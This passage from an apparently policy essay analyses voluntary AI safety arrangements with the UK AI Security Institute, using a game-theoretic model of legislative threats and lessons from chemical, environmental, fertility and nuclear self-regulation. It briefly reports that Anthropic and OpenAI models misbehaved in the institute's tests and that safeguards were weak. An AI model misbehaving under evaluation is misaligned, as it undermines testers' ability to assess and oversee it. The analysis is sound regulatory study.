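which means that p must be at least (c + h − b) ÷ L. The following numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If b is 2, c is 5 and h is 0, cooperating costs the developer 3 more than it gains. With L at 40, it will still cooperate if refusing would raise the chance of the law by at least 3/40, or 7.5 percentage points. Competition might raise c to 12, because a delay now lets a rival launch first. The home government might then object as well, with a penalty of 20.

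| Situation (invented numbers) | b | c | h | p needed if L = 40 | p needed if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary request | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7.5% | 30% |
| Strong competition | 2 | 12 | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| Strong competition and a hostile home government | 2 | 12 | 20 | 75% | Impossible |

The last column shows that a middle-sized country has less leverage over developers than a large one. A law that affects only British sales would cost a developer less than an American law would, so Britain has to make its threat to legislate much more believable to get the same cooperation.

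Even a 75-point increase in the chance of a law would be almost impossible to reach. If developers already think a law has an even chance of passing, a refusal can add at most 50 points. The threat therefore works best when the decision to legislate depends on how companies behave. Companies have no reason to cooperate if the government will never legislate, or if it certainly will, except that in the second case they may hope to influence the details. After Labour's long delay over its promised bill, developers could reasonably treat p as small.

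A government can also raise the benefit, b. In the first row, a benefit of 5 would make the threat unnecessary, which is roughly how AISI works. In the third row, the benefit would have to reach 32, and expert testing is unlikely to be worth that much to a company in a dispute with Washington.

In the model, the cost of cooperating, c, is low when the government wants a jailbreak fixed and high when it wants a release delayed. This may explain why AISI's findings have led to many fixes but no known delay.

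When the request comes from the home government, a developer faces a penalty for refusing. Suppose b is 2, c is 12, the penalty is 20 and there is no chance of a law. The developer cooperates because b plus the penalty is 22, which exceeds c. The American task force could therefore demand incident reports without offering much or proposing a statute.

The model leaves out a good deal, including disagreement within companies. Some people in them care about safety for its own sake, which could be counted as part of b. The model also assumes that developers dislike the law. But OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for binding rules, and L could be negative for them if a law would hold back their rivals more. Threatening them with that law would then give them no reason to cooperate.

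Economists developed this kind of reasoning for pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements that companies join because legislators might otherwise act. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, raises the less encouraging possibility that governments may turn to voluntary agreements, a weak tool, when political opposition has made a tax impossible. The agreement then exists because the chance of legislation is close to zero, and companies will promise little more than they already planned to do. Such a promise can also reduce the threat of legislation, since legislators who see companies doing something may feel less need for a law.

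### The free-rider problem

A new law usually applies to the whole industry, so each company would like the others to make the sacrifices that prevent it. Suppose there are ten developers with the numbers in the first row of the table, and each refusal raises the chance of a law by 5 percentage points. A company that refuses saves 3 and adds only 2 to its own expected costs (5% of 40), so it refuses. If all ten refuse, the chance of a law rises by 50 percentage points, and each company saves 3 but adds 20 to its expected costs.

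Cooperation does not always collapse when some companies free-ride. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a common target, and finds that some companies still have reason to take part even though others do not. In frontier AI, the companies that take part would probably be the largest developers, because a refusal by OpenAI would alarm legislators more than one by a little-known company. The Seoul record fits this fairly well, since all the leading American developers wrote a safety framework, while eight other signatories did not.

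Frontier AI has few developers, so free riding is less of a problem than in most industries. It will get worse if more companies reach the frontier, especially companies that governments have less contact with. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of self-regulation in the chemical industry, suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the rest to comply.

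A government can also attach consequences to each company's own refusal. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* describes a Danish scheme that gave energy-intensive firms almost complete rebates on green taxes if they signed an agreement to use energy more efficiently. A firm that did not carry out its agreement had to repay the rebate, regardless of what other firms did. None of the voluntary AI arrangements has anything similar.

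### What happened in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the main American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes with more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no targets for how much, and each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of the first major study, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

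King and Lenox published that study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file by law, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of production.

Large and well-known companies joined more often, as the free-rider model predicts, but so did companies that polluted more than similar firms. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. Emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the period, which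 the association could easily have presented as proof that its programme worked.

Members may have gained something anyway. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one firm did less damage to other chemical companies after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox suggest that membership can make it hard to tell good companies from bad ones.

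Later research found mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. However, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership made accidents 69.3% less likely, or about three fewer a year for every 100 plants. A different statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large.

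Both findings could be true if companies used the programme's advice where it served their own interests. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its staff, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

One of the programme's supporters, quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), answered the early criticism by saying that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification. Outside certification of the wider programme became compulsory in 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no detectable average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant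 effect on accidents, although accidents are rare enough that a study could miss a modest improvement.

Responsible Care closely resembles the Seoul commitments. In both, companies adopt procedures, choose their own targets and largely judge their own performance. The certification studies also give reason for concern about the White House Accord, which relies on outside auditors but has no penalties. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that King came to think successful programmes need both an impartial check and outside pressure, either from campaign groups or from the threat of regulation.

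The comparison is weaker for AISI because it is a government body that tests the product itself. Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the compulsory emissions reports, so an AI programme that failed as Responsible Care did would be much harder to expose. However, many of the dangers that worry governments are closer to accidents than to routine pollution, and Responsible Care seems to have done some good in preventing accidents.

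### Other voluntary environmental programmes

The evidence from beyond this one industry is not much better. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviewed research on government programmes that encourage companies to protect the environment voluntarily. There may be 200 of these in the United States and more than 300 in the EU. Any benefits researchers found were usually small, and the programmes worked best when companies also faced community pressure and a real threat of regulation.

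The American 33/50 programme shows how hard it is to measure the effect of a voluntary agreement. In the early 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, first by 33% and then by 50%. One study credited the programme with a 28% reduction in its first three years. Another found that companies had made most of the cuts before the programme started. A third found no benefit in the chemical industry once it excluded two chemicals that companies already had to phase out under an international treaty. The agency had also announced plans to regulate most of the 17, so the threat of regulation may have caused much of the reduction. It is similarly hard to tell how much of the safety work at OpenAI or Google resulted from the 2023 White House commitments, and there is far less data to go on.

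Strict programmes had trouble attracting members, which Coglianese and Nash call a "participation paradox". The agencies that offered the largest rewards also tended to set the toughest conditions for joining. The Environmental Protection Agency's flagship programme for environmental leaders had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. The agency's inspectors still found that some members broke more rules and released more toxic chemicals than the average for their sector. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports research on more than 30,000 firms, in which companies outside voluntary programmes performed 7.7% better than those inside. The gap might partly reflect which companies chose to join.

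The seven programmes that Resources examined in the United States, Europe and Japan had effects of between zero and 28%, and those on energy and climate typically achieved about 5%. Stronger incentives led more companies to join but made little difference to how much each one improved. The article therefore concludes that voluntary programmes are hard to recommend to a government that wants major changes in behaviour.

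These percentages don't apply to frontier AI. A 5% cut in energy use is valuable when thousands of firms achieve it, but blocking 5% more jailbreaks may achieve little if an attacker needs only one. Participation is also less of a problem, because a government that persuades five or six developers has covered most of the frontier. The finding about threats is more relevant, because it depends on how companies respond to incentives and not on anything specific to pollution.

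### Fertility clinics and nuclear power

Britain's regulation of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a more encouraging example. In 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a statutory body to license fertility treatment and research on human embryos. The government was slow to legislate, so the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists created a Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985. It published guidelines, visited clinics and approved their work, but had no legal power to close a clinic that ignored it. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and a statutory authority took over the following year.

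The model explains the clinics' cooperation well. In February 1985 MPs voted by a large majority for a backbencher's bill that would have banned embryo research. The bill later ran out of time, but the threat was obvious, and a ban would have ended researchers' work. Researchers also had reason to want a milder statute that made their position secure, and cooperating with the voluntary authority helped them show that such a statute could work.

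AISI could play a similar part by developing methods and training staff that a later regulator could use. But the clinics were in Britain, and their doctors depended on British professional bodies and often on British research money. No foreign government was likely to punish them for accepting an inspection, so h was close to zero. The developers that matter most to AISI are American. Their products also change much faster than fertility treatment did, which makes a six-year wait for a statute riskier.

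The American nuclear industry had a stronger voluntary system, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects power stations. King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care and cite research that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the political scientist Joseph Rees called a "gorilla in the closet". In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown.

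This is close to British MPs' proposal for a regulator alongside AISI. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has only a few companies. But regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators, which made it easier for them to cooperate, while AI developers compete fiercely. AI is also harder to inspect. As Rost points out, international nuclear safeguards inspectors can count centrifuges and measure nuclear material, whereas an AI evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

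### Could the companies capture AISI?

Regulatory capture happens when a public body begins to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee, and it can happen without bribery. AISI's managers have a reason not to embarrass a company that might withhold its next model. Staff who used to work for the developers, or hope to later, could unknowingly adopt the industry's view of which risks are acceptable. This kind of capture would be hard to see from outside because it would mostly affect what AISI left out, published late or worded too gently.

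There are some reasons for suspicion. AISI let OpenAI and Anthropic announce the results of its 2025 safeguard tests, and ministers won't say which companies have given AISI their latest models. Rost notes that no one has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access. Security is a poor excuse for withholding a list of refusals, because the list would be of little use to an attacker.

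The experience of environmental regulators is a mild warning too. Companies in the 33/50 programme received fewer inspections than others, according to Coglianese and Nash, although the agency had never promised this. It may have been reasonable to concentrate on less cooperative companies, but it would have been a mistake if some members had joined to avoid attention, as King and Lenox suspected chemical companies of doing.

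The evidence against capture is stronger than these suspicions. Some of AISI's findings show that a model is powerful, which can help a company sell it, but others are embarrassing for developers. Its 2025 trends report described weak safeguards, and it also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models misbehaved in its own tests in July 2026. Taxpayers fund AISI, so it does not depend on developers for money.

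AISI can examine open-weight models without anyone's permission, so a better test would be to compare how it reports flaws in them with how it reports comparable flaws in closed models. If it reports the open-weight flaws sooner or more bluntly, its need for access to closed models may be affecting its judgement. Researchers would have to take into account that a closed model's developer can fix a flaw before AISI publishes it.

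A statute would remove only part of the danger. With a legal right of access, AISI would have less reason to fear losing access to the next model after a harsh report. But regulators also hire from the industry and need its technical knowledge. Rost cites criticism that the EU gave companies better access than civil society groups when it drew up its code of practice under the AI Act. AISI also depends on ministers, who have their own reasons to please developers, such as attracting investment. Rost counts two changes to AISI's mandate in its first 15 months, which moved it towards national security and left discrimination and wider social harms outside its remit.
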